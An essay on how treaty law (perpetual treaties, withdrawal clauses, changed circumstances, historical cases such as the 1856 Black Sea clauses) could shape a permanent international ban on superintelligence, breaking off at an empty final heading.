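# Perpetual treaties, withdrawal clauses and peremptory norms as models for a permanent ban on superintelligence

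## How treaties bind and end, and what a permanent AI ban would have to settle

International law offers several ways to make a commitment last. States can write a treaty without an exit clause, which is the article that sets out whether and how a party may leave. They can write a treaty with no end date but let members leave after giving notice, or allow changes only through a very demanding procedure. A few rules are also peremptory norms, which states may not set aside by agreement. A permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, would have to use one or more of these forms. Each has a record, in one case going back to 1856, that helps in choosing among them.

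The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, sets out the general rules for making and ending treaties. Many of these rules are defaults, which apply unless the negotiators of a treaty agreed otherwise in its text.

### How a state becomes bound

Under the Convention, a treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, even if it is called a covenant or a protocol. To join, a state usually has a representative sign the text and later ratifies it, which is the formal act of consent. Governments use the time between the two to get approval at home, which in the United States requires two thirds of the Senate. During this time, Article 18 requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state that missed the signing can often join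 later by accession, which has the same effect as ratification.

A treaty binds a state that has ratified it only once the treaty enters into force, on the terms its drafters chose. The state then becomes a "party". Many treaties require a fixed number of ratifications. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by particular states, and it is still not in force because some of them have never ratified. Drafters of a superintelligence ban would have reason to include the same requirement, since the ban would achieve little without the states that host the leading AI developers. But this would give each of those states a veto. A treaty with this requirement would presumably also end if one of the required states later withdrew, according to a commentary on the Convention cited by Helfer (2012) in *Terminating Treaties*.

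Once a treaty is in force, Article 26 makes it binding on the parties and requires them to perform it in good faith. Lawyers call this rule *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"). Under Article 27, a party cannot use its own domestic law to justify a failure to perform.

Of the two states whose participation would matter most to an AI ban, China is a party to the Convention and the United States is not. China acceded in 1997, with a reservation to Article 66, under which one party can take another to the International Court of Justice in disputes about peremptory norms. The United States signed in 1970 but has never ratified. The State Department nevertheless regards many of the Convention's provisions as customary law, which binds the United States without ratification. Helfer calls it an open question whether the exit rules have that status. He also notes that the United States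 purported to leave a protocol on consular disputes with immediate effect, although Article 56 of the Convention, the default rule for treaties without an exit clause, requires twelve months' notice. A treaty meant to hold both countries would do better to state its own exit terms than to rely on the defaults.

### Three meanings of "permanent"

People who call a treaty permanent may mean that it has no end date, that no party has a right to leave on its own, or that the parties cannot change or repeal it even if they all agree. An invented case shows how a treaty can be permanent in one of these senses but not another.

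Suppose ten states around a lake sign a treaty banning a pesticide. Article 8 gives the treaty unlimited duration, and Article 9 lets any party withdraw on six months' notice. If one state gives notice on 1 January of the third year, it must keep to the ban until the end of June and may then use the pesticide again. The other nine remain bound, and the treaty still has unlimited duration. Now suppose the treaty had no Article 9 and Article 8 set a term of twenty years. The treaty would have an end date, but no state could withdraw in the third year simply because it wanted to. Under either version, all the parties could agree to repeal the ban at any time.

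Under Article 42 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty can end, and a party can withdraw, only through the treaty's own provisions or the Convention's. Article 54 provides two ordinary routes, which are to follow the treaty's terms or, at any time, to obtain the consent of all the parties. Other articles add narrow grounds, such as a serious breach by another party or a fundamental change of circumstances. As Helfer explains, a state that announces its departure by any other route remains a party, and it may be in breach if it stops performing.

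Article 54 also limits how permanent a treaty can be, because the parties can end any treaty if they all agree. Drafters can choose how many parties it takes to amend the text, for instance by requiring a three-quarters vote followed by ratification. Otherwise, Articles 39 and 40 let the parties amend a multilateral treaty by agreement. All of them may take part in the negotiation, and the amendment does not bind a party that stays out of it. The rules for amendment are separate from the rules for withdrawal, so a ban that is very hard to repeal could still let states withdraw very easily.

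The law also treats leaving a treaty differently from breaching it. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) describes exit as public and lawful, whereas a breach is unlawful and often hidden. The remaining parties can deny the leaver the treaty's benefits where possible, but they cannot use the treaty's sanctions against it or respond with breaches of their own. To limit abuse of exit, the leaver's obligations continue in full during the notice period, and it remains responsible afterwards for violations it committed before leaving.

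### Law that binds without a treaty

Some international law is unwritten. Customary international law consists of rules that states generally follow and accept as legally required. A practice that states follow only out of habit or courtesy does not qualify. The immunity of diplomats from arrest was a customary rule long before states put it into a treaty.

Custom could extend a permanent ban to states that never joined the treaty and to states that leave it. A treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it (Article 34), but a rule that first appeared in a treaty may become custom and then bind outsiders too (Article 38). A state that leaves a treaty still owes whatever custom independently requires of it (Article 43). On the prevailing view, a state cannot withdraw from custom as it can from many treaties. At most, it can escape a rule by objecting persistently while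 the rule is forming. *CIL and Withdrawal in the Age of Treaties* (Bradley and Gulati 2010) calls this the "Mandatory View" and argues that an international legal system could also work if states had some rights to withdraw from custom. If that is right, custom would secure a permanent ban less firmly than it appears to, though the argument is more about how the law could operate than about how most lawyers now read it.

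### How common exit clauses are, and how often states use them

Treaties with no way out are rare. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, Koremenos (2016) examined a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, the public register of treaties, and found withdrawal clauses in 70 percent of them. Only 13 agreements, about 6 percent, had no withdrawal clause, no escape clause (a provision for relief from obligations without leaving) and no end date. The opening chapter of the same book, *The Continent of International Law*, adds that the typical agreement has a finite duration. This surprised some political scientists, who had expected states to limit their own future choices to make their promises believable.

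The share of treaties with an exit clause varies by subject. Helfer reports an earlier study by Koremenos and Nau of 142 agreements, 60 percent of which had one. Human rights agreements almost always did, while more than half of the security agreements did not. Most of the agreements in the sample were bilateral, so it is a weak guide to how states would draft a worldwide ban. Multilateral arms control treaties commonly have exit clauses. Unusually, these require a departing state to give its reasons but let it decide for itself whether they suffice.

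An express prohibition on leaving is rarer still. In 2005 Helfer gave the example of the American lease of Guantánamo Bay, which continues until the United States and Cuba both agree to change it, provided that the Americans do not abandon the base. But in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (2019), he wrote that he knew of no international instrument that expressly prohibits withdrawal. He may have stopped counting the lease because it requires joint consent rather than expressly forbidding exit. A superintelligence treaty that expressly forbade exit would therefore have almost no precedent.

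Helfer describes exit clauses as a kind of insurance. A government that can leave if an agreement turns out badly is readier to join, and may accept deeper commitments. But if leaving is too easy, parties will do it or threaten to whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and the others will put less effort into complying with an agreement that may not last. Forbidding withdrawal keeps out states that are not serious, but it may also leave too few members, or members who break the treaty because they cannot lawfully leave it. A ban on superintelligence has to include every state able to build it, so losing even one of them would seriously weaken the ban.

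Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals (also called denunciations) from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, though his 2012 chapter gives 1,546. Of 5,416 registered agreements, at least one state had withdrawn from only 191, or 3.5 percent. He excluded bilateral treaties and treaties without an exit clause, so his count doesn't show how often states leave treaties that lack one.

Newer datasets show a similar pattern. *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) studies multilateral treaties in the UN register from 1945 to 2010. A conference version counts 2,579 treaties with 74,255 ratifications and 1,430 withdrawals. Only 572 of the withdrawals were unilateral, meaning that one state left while the others remained bound, which is fewer than one unilateral withdrawal per hundred ratifications. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit* (Bang-Jensen 2022), a doctoral thesis covering 1919 to 2019, identifies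 more than 4,800 withdrawals, with peaks in periods of upheaval such as decolonization and the end of the Cold War. The longer period explains part of the higher total, and different counting rules probably explain some of the rest.

States leave security treaties especially rarely. These make up about 9 percent of the treaties in Schmidt's data but account for only 9 of the 222 first exits, about 4 percent. Bang-Jensen likewise finds that states leave economic, labour and environmental agreements more often. This is only mildly reassuring for an AI ban, because the register omits governments that stop complying without sending a notice, and one exit from an arms treaty can do more damage than dozens from old labour conventions.

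States sometimes withdraw without meaning to leave for good. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) describes withdrawal as often a last attempt to negotiate change after efforts from inside have failed. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s to press for reforms, and later rejoined both.

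A state that leaves a treaty does lose some cooperation from other states. Schmidt compared how often treaty members and non-members ratified other agreements with the departing state before and after it left. Members ratified 7 to 8 percent fewer afterwards, while non-members did not change their behaviour significantly. This suggests that the damage comes more from broken relations with former partners than from a worldwide loss of reputation. For an average treaty with about 25 members, Schmidt estimates a loss of 29 ratifications over seven years, out of an expected 368. That might well deter a government from leaving a fisheries agreement, but it seems unlikely to deter one convinced that its security depended on building superintelligence first.

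### Pause, conditional prohibition and permanent ban

Proposals to stop superintelligence differ in whether and how the stop would end. A pause halts development for a limited time. A conditional prohibition lasts until stated conditions are met, such as proof that superintelligence would be safe. A permanent ban has no end date and no stated condition for ending it.

Treaty drafters already have tools for a pause and for a conditional prohibition. A pause corresponds to a treaty of fixed duration, perhaps with an option to renew. A conditional prohibition corresponds to a clause that ends a treaty when a particular event occurs or when a body set up under the treaty so decides. Helfer lists both among the common types. A conditional prohibition is harder to draft because the parties must agree on who judges whether the condition has been met. If each party may decide for itself that someone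 has proved safety, the prohibition will last only as long as the most impatient party wants it to. If a joint body decides, the parties will argue about its membership and voting rule instead.

A permanent ban leaves no room for disputes over whether a condition for lifting it has been met. But permanence determines only how long the treaty lasts, not whether a state can leave it. A permanent ban that any party can leave at three months' notice may bind a state less firmly than a conditional prohibition with no exit clause. A conditional prohibition is also permanent in practice if nobody ever meets its condition. The existing draft treaties combine these features in different ways, so their titles are a poor guide to how long they would bind anyone.

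### Four questions to put to every case

The historical cases differ in almost everything, from a defeated empire's warships to mining in Antarctica. Four questions make them comparable.

How long a treaty limit lasts may depend on whether a state negotiated it freely or accepted it after losing a war, even if the wording is identical. Consent within the state matters too. Joining a treaty often requires a vote in the legislature, while leaving may take only a short letter from the foreign minister. *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict* (Helfer, 2019) found that only 43 of 190 written constitutions contain any rule on withdrawal or termination, though nearly all of those 43 require the legislature's approval for at least some exits. In most countries the executive has acted alone. A later government could therefore abandon a permanent ban without a vote, even if parliament had ratified it.

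A permanent ban would also have to settle how people can change it later. It would govern people who had no part in making it and who may know far more than its drafters about whether superintelligence can be made safe. The amendment procedure would determine how many states must agree to a change, whether particular states hold a veto, and whether a review takes place on a set date or only on request.

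A treaty's text usually sets the grounds on which a state may leave and the notice it must give, often six months or a year. What happens next also depends on the other parties, which may object, bargain, retaliate or leave too. For a ban on a technology, the length of the notice period should depend on breakout time, which is how long a state that breaks or leaves the ban would need to build the banned technology. Six months' notice is generous if that would take five years, but of little use if it would take five weeks.

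The last question is whether the rule binds states that never agreed to it. A treaty by itself binds an outside state only if that state expressly accepts the obligation in writing (Article 35). Some treaties work well enough anyway, because an outsider can do limited harm. Outsiders would be a bigger problem for a superintelligence ban if, as its advocates fear, one successful project anywhere could endanger everyone. Some advocates therefore look beyond treaties to custom and peremptory norms.

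## The Black Sea clauses of 1856: an arms limit meant to last forever

Russia lost the Crimean War of 1853–1856 to an alliance of the Ottoman Empire, Britain, France and Sardinia. The peace settlement, the *Treaty of Paris of 1856*, included a naval arms limit with no end date. Article XI opened the Black Sea to merchant ships of every nation and closed it "in perpetuity" to warships, including those of Russia and the Ottoman Empire, the two powers on its coast. In Article XIII the tsar and the sultan promised not to keep or build naval arsenals on its shores. The two empires could still keep some light vessels for coastal duties, under a separate convention between them, and each party to the treaty could station two more at the mouths of the Danube. Under Article XIV, nobody could annul or change that convention without the consent of all the treaty's signatories. The treaty had no exit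 clause and no procedure for reviewing the limit.

The terms applied to both empires but restricted Russia far more. The Russian government later set out its complaint in a note that appeared in English in The Times' *The Treaty of 1856*. The Ottomans could still keep any number of warships in the Straits and the Aegean, and Britain and France could assemble theirs in the Mediterranean. The Straits were closed to foreign warships only in peacetime, so in a war hostile fleets could enter the Black Sea, where Russia had almost no navy to defend its coast.

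Russia signed to end a war it was losing, and the law of the time accepted treaties made under such pressure. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention now makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the United Nations Charter. If a coalition threatened to bomb a reluctant state's data centres until it joined a superintelligence ban, the resulting treaty could be void unless the Charter permitted the threat.

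### Russia repudiates the clauses

On 31 October 1870 the Russian foreign minister, Prince Gorchakov, informed the other parties in a circular that the tsar no longer considered himself bound by the treaty's restrictions on his rights in the Black Sea. France, which had guaranteed the settlement of 1856 together with Britain and Austria, was then losing a war with Prussia.

According to Distefano (2004), in *Le Protocole de Londres du 17 janvier 1871*, the Prussian chancellor Bismarck advised Gorchakov to break the clauses quietly by building a fleet and waiting for protests. Gorchakov refused, because Russia cared more about having its right to a fleet recognized than about the ships themselves. When Russia went to war with the Ottomans later in the decade, it still had hardly any navy in the Black Sea.

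The circular's first reason was that other states had already broken the treaty. Moldavia and Wallachia, whose status the settlement had fixed, had gone through a series of revolutions contrary to the treaty's terms, and foreign warships had passed through the Straits. The second reason was that circumstances had changed, because ironclad warships, which the negotiators of 1856 had not foreseen, had widened the gap between Russia's few light vessels and other countries' navies. Distefano does not find the argument that the treaty had been breached frivolous by the standards of the day. Vattel, the eighteenth-century jurist whom foreign ministries still treated as an authority, had written that the injured party to a broken peace treaty could free itself from corresponding obligations.

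Lord Granville, the British foreign secretary, replied on 10 November. He was willing to consider a request for changes, but he objected that Russia had instead announced a decision and made itself the only judge of its own complaint. He argued that if the other powers accepted this, every treaty would depend on the discretion of each party. The Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, Count Beust, added that the Russian doctrine might make treaties easier to conclude but would not make them solid.

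No power was willing to go to war over the clauses. Bismarck proposed a conference, which opened in London on 17 January 1871. Its first act was a protocol, often called the London Declaration. In it, the powers, including Russia, recognized as "an essential principle of the law of nations" that no state can free itself from a treaty or change its terms without the consent of the other parties.

The conference then took up Russia's request. The Russian delegate, Baron Brunnow, said that "in perpetuity" was an unfortunate choice of words, since nobody can stop the effects of time. Granville conceded that the remark had some value. The Ottoman delegate answered that the treaty was too recent for time to have weakened its justification, but he had instructions to negotiate in return for guarantees and compensation. On 13 March a new treaty repealed Articles XI, XIII and XIV, along with the separate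 convention. In exchange, the sultan gained the power to open the Straits in peacetime to friendly and allied warships if he needed them to uphold what remained of the 1856 treaty.

Lawyers have disagreed about how much the declaration mattered. The English jurist W. E. Hall thought it enough that the leading powers had affirmed the rule, though he admitted that Russia was "given what she had affected to take". Distefano also regards the declaration as more than a face-saving gesture, because Russia had to submit its claim to the other parties and obtain their consent. But he suspects that when a treaty has no procedure for revision, repudiating it is often the surest way to get it revised.

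Later governments cited the declaration against states that broke treaties, but in the following three cases those states kept what they wanted. In 1886 Russia ended the free-port status of Batum, which the Treaty of Berlin had fixed eight years earlier. Britain cited the declaration in protest but did nothing more. When Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia in 1908, contrary to the same treaty, it had to seek the other parties' consent afterwards and compensate the Ottomans. In 1935, after Germany reintroduced conscription in breach of the Treaty of Versailles, the Council of the League of Nations repeated the declaration almost word for word, but Germany went on rearming.

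If a great power repudiated a superintelligence ban, the others might likewise prefer renegotiating to fighting, but they would have less time to do it. The powers in London could bargain for weeks because Russia would have needed years to build a fleet. If a state could build superintelligence within a few months of leaving the ban, it might finish before a conference reached any agreement.

Another part of the same settlement lasted much longer. A convention annexed to the Treaty of Paris barred Russia from fortifying the Åland Islands in the Baltic. Russia fortified them during the First World War, but in 1921 Finland, by then independent, accepted a new treaty on their demilitarization, and they remain demilitarized. That restriction covered only a small archipelago, whereas the Black Sea clauses exposed the whole southern coast of Russia, a great power that had resented them from the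 start.

### Mill's case for treaties with an end date

In *Treaty Obligations*, an essay in the *Fortnightly Review* of December 1870, the philosopher John Stuart Mill drew a general argument from the crisis. He began with the problem that nations must be able to trust each other's word, yet there are treaties they ought not to keep. In 1813 Prussia and Austria broke their treaties with Napoleon and joined the war against him, and Mill thought no impartial person blamed them. The example showed that the duty to keep treaties has limits, though he considered Russia's case far weaker. He wanted rules that would make such conflicts of duty rarer.

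Mill thought that a state which has imposed harsh terms on a weaker one seldom releases it voluntarily, so if the terms have no end date, the weaker state can usually escape only by a lawless act. To prevent this, he proposed two rules for nations to follow when they make a treaty.

Mill's first rule was that nations should not impose conditions that the other side cannot reasonably be expected to keep. He regarded the community of nations as a republic of equals, and he thought a treaty violated that equality if it limited one country's army or fleet, or forbade it to fortify its own territory, while others accepted no equivalent limit. Mill allowed such terms only as a temporary penalty for wrongdoing. He thought they should end once most of the adult population had grown up since the offence, because most of those bearing the penalty would then have had no part in it.

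Mill's other rule was that nations should conclude treaties only for a term of years. He argued that they cannot rightfully bind themselves or others further ahead than people can foresee, since a change of circumstances may make it wrong or unwise to keep the promise. Parties that still found the agreement useful could renew it, and a state that disliked its obligations would be more likely to wait for a lawful release if it knew one was coming. The perpetual Black Sea clauses lasted fourteen years, but Mill guessed that Russia would have kept to them for twenty or even twenty-five if the treaty had set that as the term.

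Mill condemned Russia for breaking the treaty without first trying every means of getting Europe's consent. But he opposed a war to enforce an obligation that he thought Britain should never have imposed. He wanted Britain to protest, reserve its rights and, if possible, agree with the other powers to repeal the clauses.

A superintelligence ban that applied equally to every country would satisfy Mill's rule about equality, though it might still be hard to keep if some countries had far more to gain from building the technology. A permanent ban would break his rule about duration. By his reasoning, the parties should adopt a ban for perhaps twenty-five years and then decide whether to renew it.

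That advice depends on Mill's stated assumption that the parties to almost any contract between nations could frame its terms to protect each side from undue loss if the other did not renew. This is plausible for trade or harbour dues. But if advocates of a ban on superintelligence are right about the danger, one state's decision not to renew could cause a loss that no clause could repair. The limits on foresight that Mill described also apply to fixed terms, because people who cannot foresee whether a ban will still be wise in fifty years cannot foresee whether it will be wise to let one lapse on a fixed date.

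Mill had already argued his case in letters to the press, and *The Peacemongers*, in the weekly Spectator of 26 November 1870, answered him before his essay appeared. It accepted that treaties cannot be perpetual and saw advantages in fixed terms, but objected that fixed terms would require a congress every few years and that each expiry might become an occasion for war. It suggested that treaties could instead have no end date, with each party free to withdraw after a year's notice. If the Treaty of Paris had contained such a clause, Russia could have left without insult or illegality, and the other powers would only have had to decide whether a neutral Black Sea was worth a war.

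Many modern treaties use a similar arrangement. The Spectator also recognized that a state willing to tear up the Black Sea clauses could equally tear up the clause requiring a year's notice. An exit clause therefore protects the other parties only if the departing state is willing to leave lawfully.

### Jefferson on the rights of the living

Mill's worry about later generations had an American precedent. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, written in September 1789, Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another. He started from the premise, which he called self-evident, that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living. Usufruct is a right to use property and enjoy its fruits during one's lifetime, but not to use it up or control it after death.

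To apply the principle, Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that a majority of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about nineteen years. After that time, he concluded, a constitution or law no longer has the consent of a living majority and should expire, and no generation should contract debts that it cannot repay within the same period. The power to repeal old laws was not an adequate substitute, he wrote, because factions, corruption and unequal representation can prevent a majority from using it. An expiry date shifts the burden of acting from those who want to repeal a law to those who want to keep it.

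In his reply, printed in *Jefferson* (1999), Madison found the doctrine not entirely compatible with "the course of human affairs". He argued that the living inherit improvements as well as burdens, and that some debts benefit later generations more than the one that incurs them. He also thought that people can tacitly consent to a law by leaving it in place. His point about inheritance carries considerable weight for a superintelligence ban, because a generation that builds a dangerous system also binds its descendants, who may be unable to undo what it did.

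Four years later Jefferson defended an inherited treaty. The United States had allied with the French monarchy in 1778, and by 1793 France was a republic at war with much of Europe. Alexander Hamilton, the Treasury secretary, argued in the cabinet that the United States could renounce or suspend the treaties because the new French government might turn into a despotism and make the alliance dangerous. Jefferson disagreed in *Opinion on Renouncing Treaties with France, 1793*. He reasoned that the treaties were between the two nations, which both still existed although each had changed its form of government. He accepted that a party could be excused if performance became impossible or self-destructive, but the danger had to be great, inevitable and imminent, and the mere possibility of France becoming a bad ally did not meet that standard.

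The two positions can be reconciled. In 1793 Jefferson rejected a change of government as a reason to drop a treaty, whereas in 1789 he had been writing about a change of people. The French treaties were only fifteen years old in 1793, so they had not reached his nineteen-year limit. Under a rule combining the two views, a superintelligence ban would survive every election and revolution for about two decades and would then need fresh consent. Jefferson did not spell out such a rule for treaties, and international law has never adopted one.

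### The reply from sovereignty

The usual legal answer to complaints about inherited treaties comes from the *Wimbledon* judgment of 1923. It was an early decision of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the Kiel Canal open to the ships of all nations at peace with it. In 1921 Germany turned away the British steamship *Wimbledon*, which was carrying munitions to Danzig for Poland. Germany argued that letting the cargo through would violate its neutrality in the war between Poland and Russia, and that no treaty could take away a sovereign state's right to stay neutral.

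The Court ruled against Germany by nine votes to three. It agreed that a treaty obligation restricts how a state may exercise its sovereign rights, but it refused to treat any such promise as giving up sovereignty, because the right to enter into international engagements is part of sovereignty. A state unable to bind itself would have less power than other states, since nobody would have reason to rely on its promises.

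This is a good answer to a government that says it is too sovereign to be bound. It is a less effective answer to someone born after the promise, who can complain that other people used up the state's power to bind itself. The judgment depends on the assumption that the state remains the same legal person while its population changes, as Jefferson argued in 1793. It does not address his question of 1789, which was why the living should accept an identity that the dead defined for them. It also does not answer objections to terms imposed by force, such as the canal clause, which Germany accepted after losing a war and repudiated in 1936.

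A treaty is in one respect harder on later generations than an old domestic law. A majority in one country can repeal its own statutes, although Jefferson thought this would be difficult. To end a treaty with no exit clause, it also needs the consent of other countries, which may refuse. The strongest complaint about a superintelligence ban would therefore come from a country whose citizens had changed their minds while people elsewhere had not. Jefferson's principle that the earth belongs to the living cannot settle that dispute, because the people elsewhere are also alive and, if the technology is as dangerous as they believe, have an interest in what their neighbour does with it.

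Later generations do have a claim to a workable procedure for revising the rule. Jefferson objected to relying on repeal because it might be formally possible but unattainable in practice. Requiring unanimity among nearly two hundred states comes close to making revision unattainable in that way.

### When changed circumstances release a state

Russia's argument from ironclads belongs to an old doctrine, *rebus sic stantibus*, under which a treaty holds only while circumstances stay the same. In the doctrine's broadest nineteenth-century form, a treaty lapsed automatically once circumstances had changed enough, and each state could decide for itself when that had happened. Distefano argues that the London Declaration rejected this version and prepared the way for a narrower one. Some later jurists, such as Franz von Liszt, held that changed circumstances entitled a state only to ask for revision,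 and only if the treaty was perpetual.

The lawyers who prepared the Vienna Convention saw the same danger. In *Second report on the law of treaties*, for the United Nations' International Law Commission, Waldock (1963) warned that states had long used legal grounds for ending treaties as pretexts to escape inconvenient obligations. His draft therefore presumed every regularly concluded treaty to be valid and made the right to denounce one subject to a procedure. It also had a separate article on treaties expressed to be perpetual. The final Convention has no such article, so the words "in perpetuity" do not exempt a treaty from the general rules. Those rules now include Article 56, the default rule on withdrawal from treaties that, like the 1856 treaty, have no provision on exit.

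Under Article 62 of the Convention, which states the modern doctrine, a state may not rely on a change of circumstances unless it meets every condition. The change must be fundamental, the parties must not have foreseen it, and it must concern circumstances that existed when they concluded the treaty. Those circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent to be bound, and the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations still to be performed. Even then, a state cannot use the plea to end a treaty if the treaty establishes a boundary, or if the change results from the state's own breach of the treaty or of any other international obligation it owes to another party.

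A state that meets these conditions may withdraw from the treaty, terminate it or suspend it. Article 65 requires the state first to notify the other parties and, except in cases of special urgency, to give them at least three months to object. If any party objects, the dispute goes to negotiation or another peaceful procedure.

The International Court of Justice applied the doctrine in *Fisheries Jurisdiction* (1973). In 1961 Britain had accepted Iceland's twelve-mile fishing zone, and the two governments had agreed that either could take a dispute over any further extension to the Court. Iceland extended the zone to fifty miles in 1972. It refused to appear before the Court and claimed that changed circumstances, including more intensive fishing around its coast, had ended the agreement. The Court accepted that Article 62 in many respects reflects customary law, which also binds countries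 outside the Convention, such as the United States. But it held that a change must make performance "something essentially different" from what the state originally undertook. Iceland had undertaken to let the Court settle disputes about wider fishing limits. More intensive fishing had not changed that obligation, and the parties had expected this sort of dispute.

*Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997) is closer to the problem of superintelligence because it involved new scientific knowledge. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary abandoned its part of the work in 1989 and announced in 1992 that it was terminating the treaty. It cited the end of communism, the project's declining profitability, advances in environmental knowledge and new environmental law.

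The Court rejected the plea. Political conditions in 1977 were relevant, but they had not been an essential basis of the parties' consent to a joint investment in energy, navigation and flood control. The project might have become less profitable, but not enough to radically transform the parties' obligations. The developments in environmental knowledge and law were not completely unforeseen, and the treaty allowed the parties to take account of them as the work proceeded. The Court added that the stability of treaties requires judges to accept the plea only in exceptional cases.

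Such cases have been extremely rare. Distefano knew of no international tribunal that had decided a case on this ground. The closest case is probably the European Court of Justice's *Racke* judgment of 1998, which let stand the European Community's suspension of a trade agreement with Yugoslavia after war broke out there.

### Would a proof of safety be enough?

Suppose that in 2030 a hundred states ban superintelligence permanently, with no exit clause, and explain in the preamble that nobody knows how to control it. In 2055 researchers publish what most experts accept as a proof that a particular design would be safe. One party notifies the others that it is withdrawing under Article 62.

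It could plausibly argue that the absence of any known method of control was an essential basis of everyone's consent, and the preamble would support it. The answer would be less clear if the preamble also mentioned the concentration of power, mass unemployment or the wish to keep humans in charge of their own affairs. A proof that the system would do what its owners wanted would not address those concerns, and might make the concentration of power worse.

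The requirement that the parties did not foresee the change would be a serious obstacle. Whether researchers might one day make superintelligence safe is central to the debate over banning it, so negotiators could hardly claim they had never considered it. The withdrawing state might reply that they had foreseen the possibility in general but not this particular method or date. *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* makes that argument difficult, because the Court treated general developments in knowledge as something the parties could have expected. But Hungary's treaty had articles that accommodated new knowledge. A permanent ban without a review clause would have no such articles, so a court might be more sympathetic to the withdrawing state. It might also conclude that states which had considered a conditional ban and chosen a permanent one had accepted the risk.

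The hardest condition to meet would probably be a radical transformation of the obligations, because the state must refrain from building superintelligence both before and after the proof. The proof changes only what the state gives up by refraining. Forgoing a machine that might kill everyone is no sacrifice, while forgoing a safe one could mean losing cures for major diseases. A bold court might say that this makes the duty essentially different from the one the state accepted. But *Fisheries Jurisdiction* looked at what the obligation required, and *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* held that a drop in the project's expected profits was not enough. A much larger loss might lead to a different result, though no existing judgment supports relying on that.

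Article 62's exclusion for a state's own breach could also matter, because researchers might be unable to establish that a design was safe without training systems that the ban prohibited. A state that had run those experiments could not rely on the result to withdraw. Another party that had kept to the treaty could rely on it, at least under this part of Article 62.

The plea would therefore most likely fail, on either the foresight condition or the content of the obligation. Drafters who want the ban to survive a proof of safety can strengthen it further by recording that they considered the possibility. If they want such a proof to end or at least reopen the ban, they cannot rely on Article 62 and will have to write the condition into the treaty, as some of the AI drafts try to do.

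## The Covenant on Civil and Political Rights: a treaty with no exit clause

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, in force since 1976, requires its parties to respect rights such as a fair trial, free expression and the freedom to leave one's own country. Like the Black Sea clauses, it has no end date and no exit clause. In 1997 North Korea announced that it was leaving, and the United Nations replied that it could not. Whether North Korea could leave depended on Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, which would also govern a superintelligence ban that had no provision on withdrawal.

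### The default rule on withdrawal

Under Article 56, a party may withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause only if it is established that the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The withdrawing state must give at least twelve months' notice.

The state that wants to leave therefore bears the burden of proof. It could prove intention with a negotiating record showing that the delegates agreed members could leave. The exception for the nature of the treaty covers agreements that nobody would expect to last in all circumstances, such as a military alliance between two governments whose relations may break down. A border treaty is the standard example of an agreement outside this exception, because neither neighbour would have settled the line if the other could reopen the question with a year's notice.

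### How the drafters replaced lists with a formula

In 1957 Gerald Fitzmaurice, who was preparing the International Law Commission's reports on treaties, proposed that a treaty with no provision on exit should last until all the parties agreed to end it. He allowed exceptions where the rest of the text implied a right to leave, and for a few kinds of treaty, such as alliances and trade agreements, whose nature required such a right.

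His successor, Waldock, was also reluctant to allow much unilateral exit until he studied what states actually wrote. Treaties on trade and technical matters had exit clauses so regularly that a missing clause was probably an oversight. Under the rules in his 1963 report, parties could leave trade treaties, alliances, technical agreements and arbitration treaties on twelve months' notice, and could also leave international organizations. Border treaties, peace treaties, disarmament treaties and general treaties that codify or develop international law would continue indefinitely. For any other treaty, he kept a presumption against exit.

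Waldock gave no separate argument for disarmament treaties. He thought states meant all the treaties on this list to create permanent arrangements. Governments that had tried to leave such treaties had nearly always pleaded coercion, error or changed circumstances, as Russia did in 1870. He took this as an implicit admission that they had no ordinary right to leave.

Most members of the Commission opposed Waldock's approach, according to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 689th meeting* (1963). Erik Castrén of Finland drew the opposite conclusion from the same treaties. He argued that if states usually write an exit clause when they want one, its absence means they decided against it. Herbert Briggs, the American member, agreed that Waldock's evidence could support either view equally well. Manfred Lachs of Poland pointed out that some treaties benefit one side early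 and the other much later, so a free right to withdraw would let the first side collect its benefits and leave.

Radhabinod Pal of India supported Waldock. Governments had repeatedly disregarded the London Declaration of 1871, and Pal preferred to assume that they did so when keeping a treaty would have harmed the millions of people in their care. He thought a regulated way out would spare them from choosing between their legal and practical duties. André Gros of France suggested that treaties of indefinite duration should instead carry an implied duty to negotiate, so that a party could not refuse to discuss changes without valid grounds. Waldock liked the idea but thought that a right to leave was what would persuade the other side to negotiate.

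The members could not agree on which treaties belonged on the lists, and Waldock accepted that a general formula might have to replace them. The draft that the Commission sent to the diplomatic conference in Vienna allowed exit only if the parties had intended it. Britain proposed adding the character of the treaty as a further ground, to cover treaties that had no end date but were temporary by nature (United Nations Conference on the Law of Treaties, *59th meeting of the Committee of the Whole*, 1968). Spain, Colombia and Venezuela wanted to reverse the presumption and allow exit in most cases. Italy and Finland opposed any loosening, and the Italian delegate said that a state that wanted a right to leave could always have one written into the treaty.

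The British proposal became the exception under which the nature of a treaty may imply a right to withdraw. *Article 56*, a legal commentary on the provision, reports that states in Vienna widely supported the result and describes it as a sound balance between stability and orderly change. The United States had preferred the Commission's stricter draft, and the Soviet Union endorsed the draft's basic principle. The United States is not a party to the Convention, but if it ever denied that the presumption against withdrawal applied to it, other countries could cite its earlier support as evidence.

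### A superintelligence ban without an exit clause

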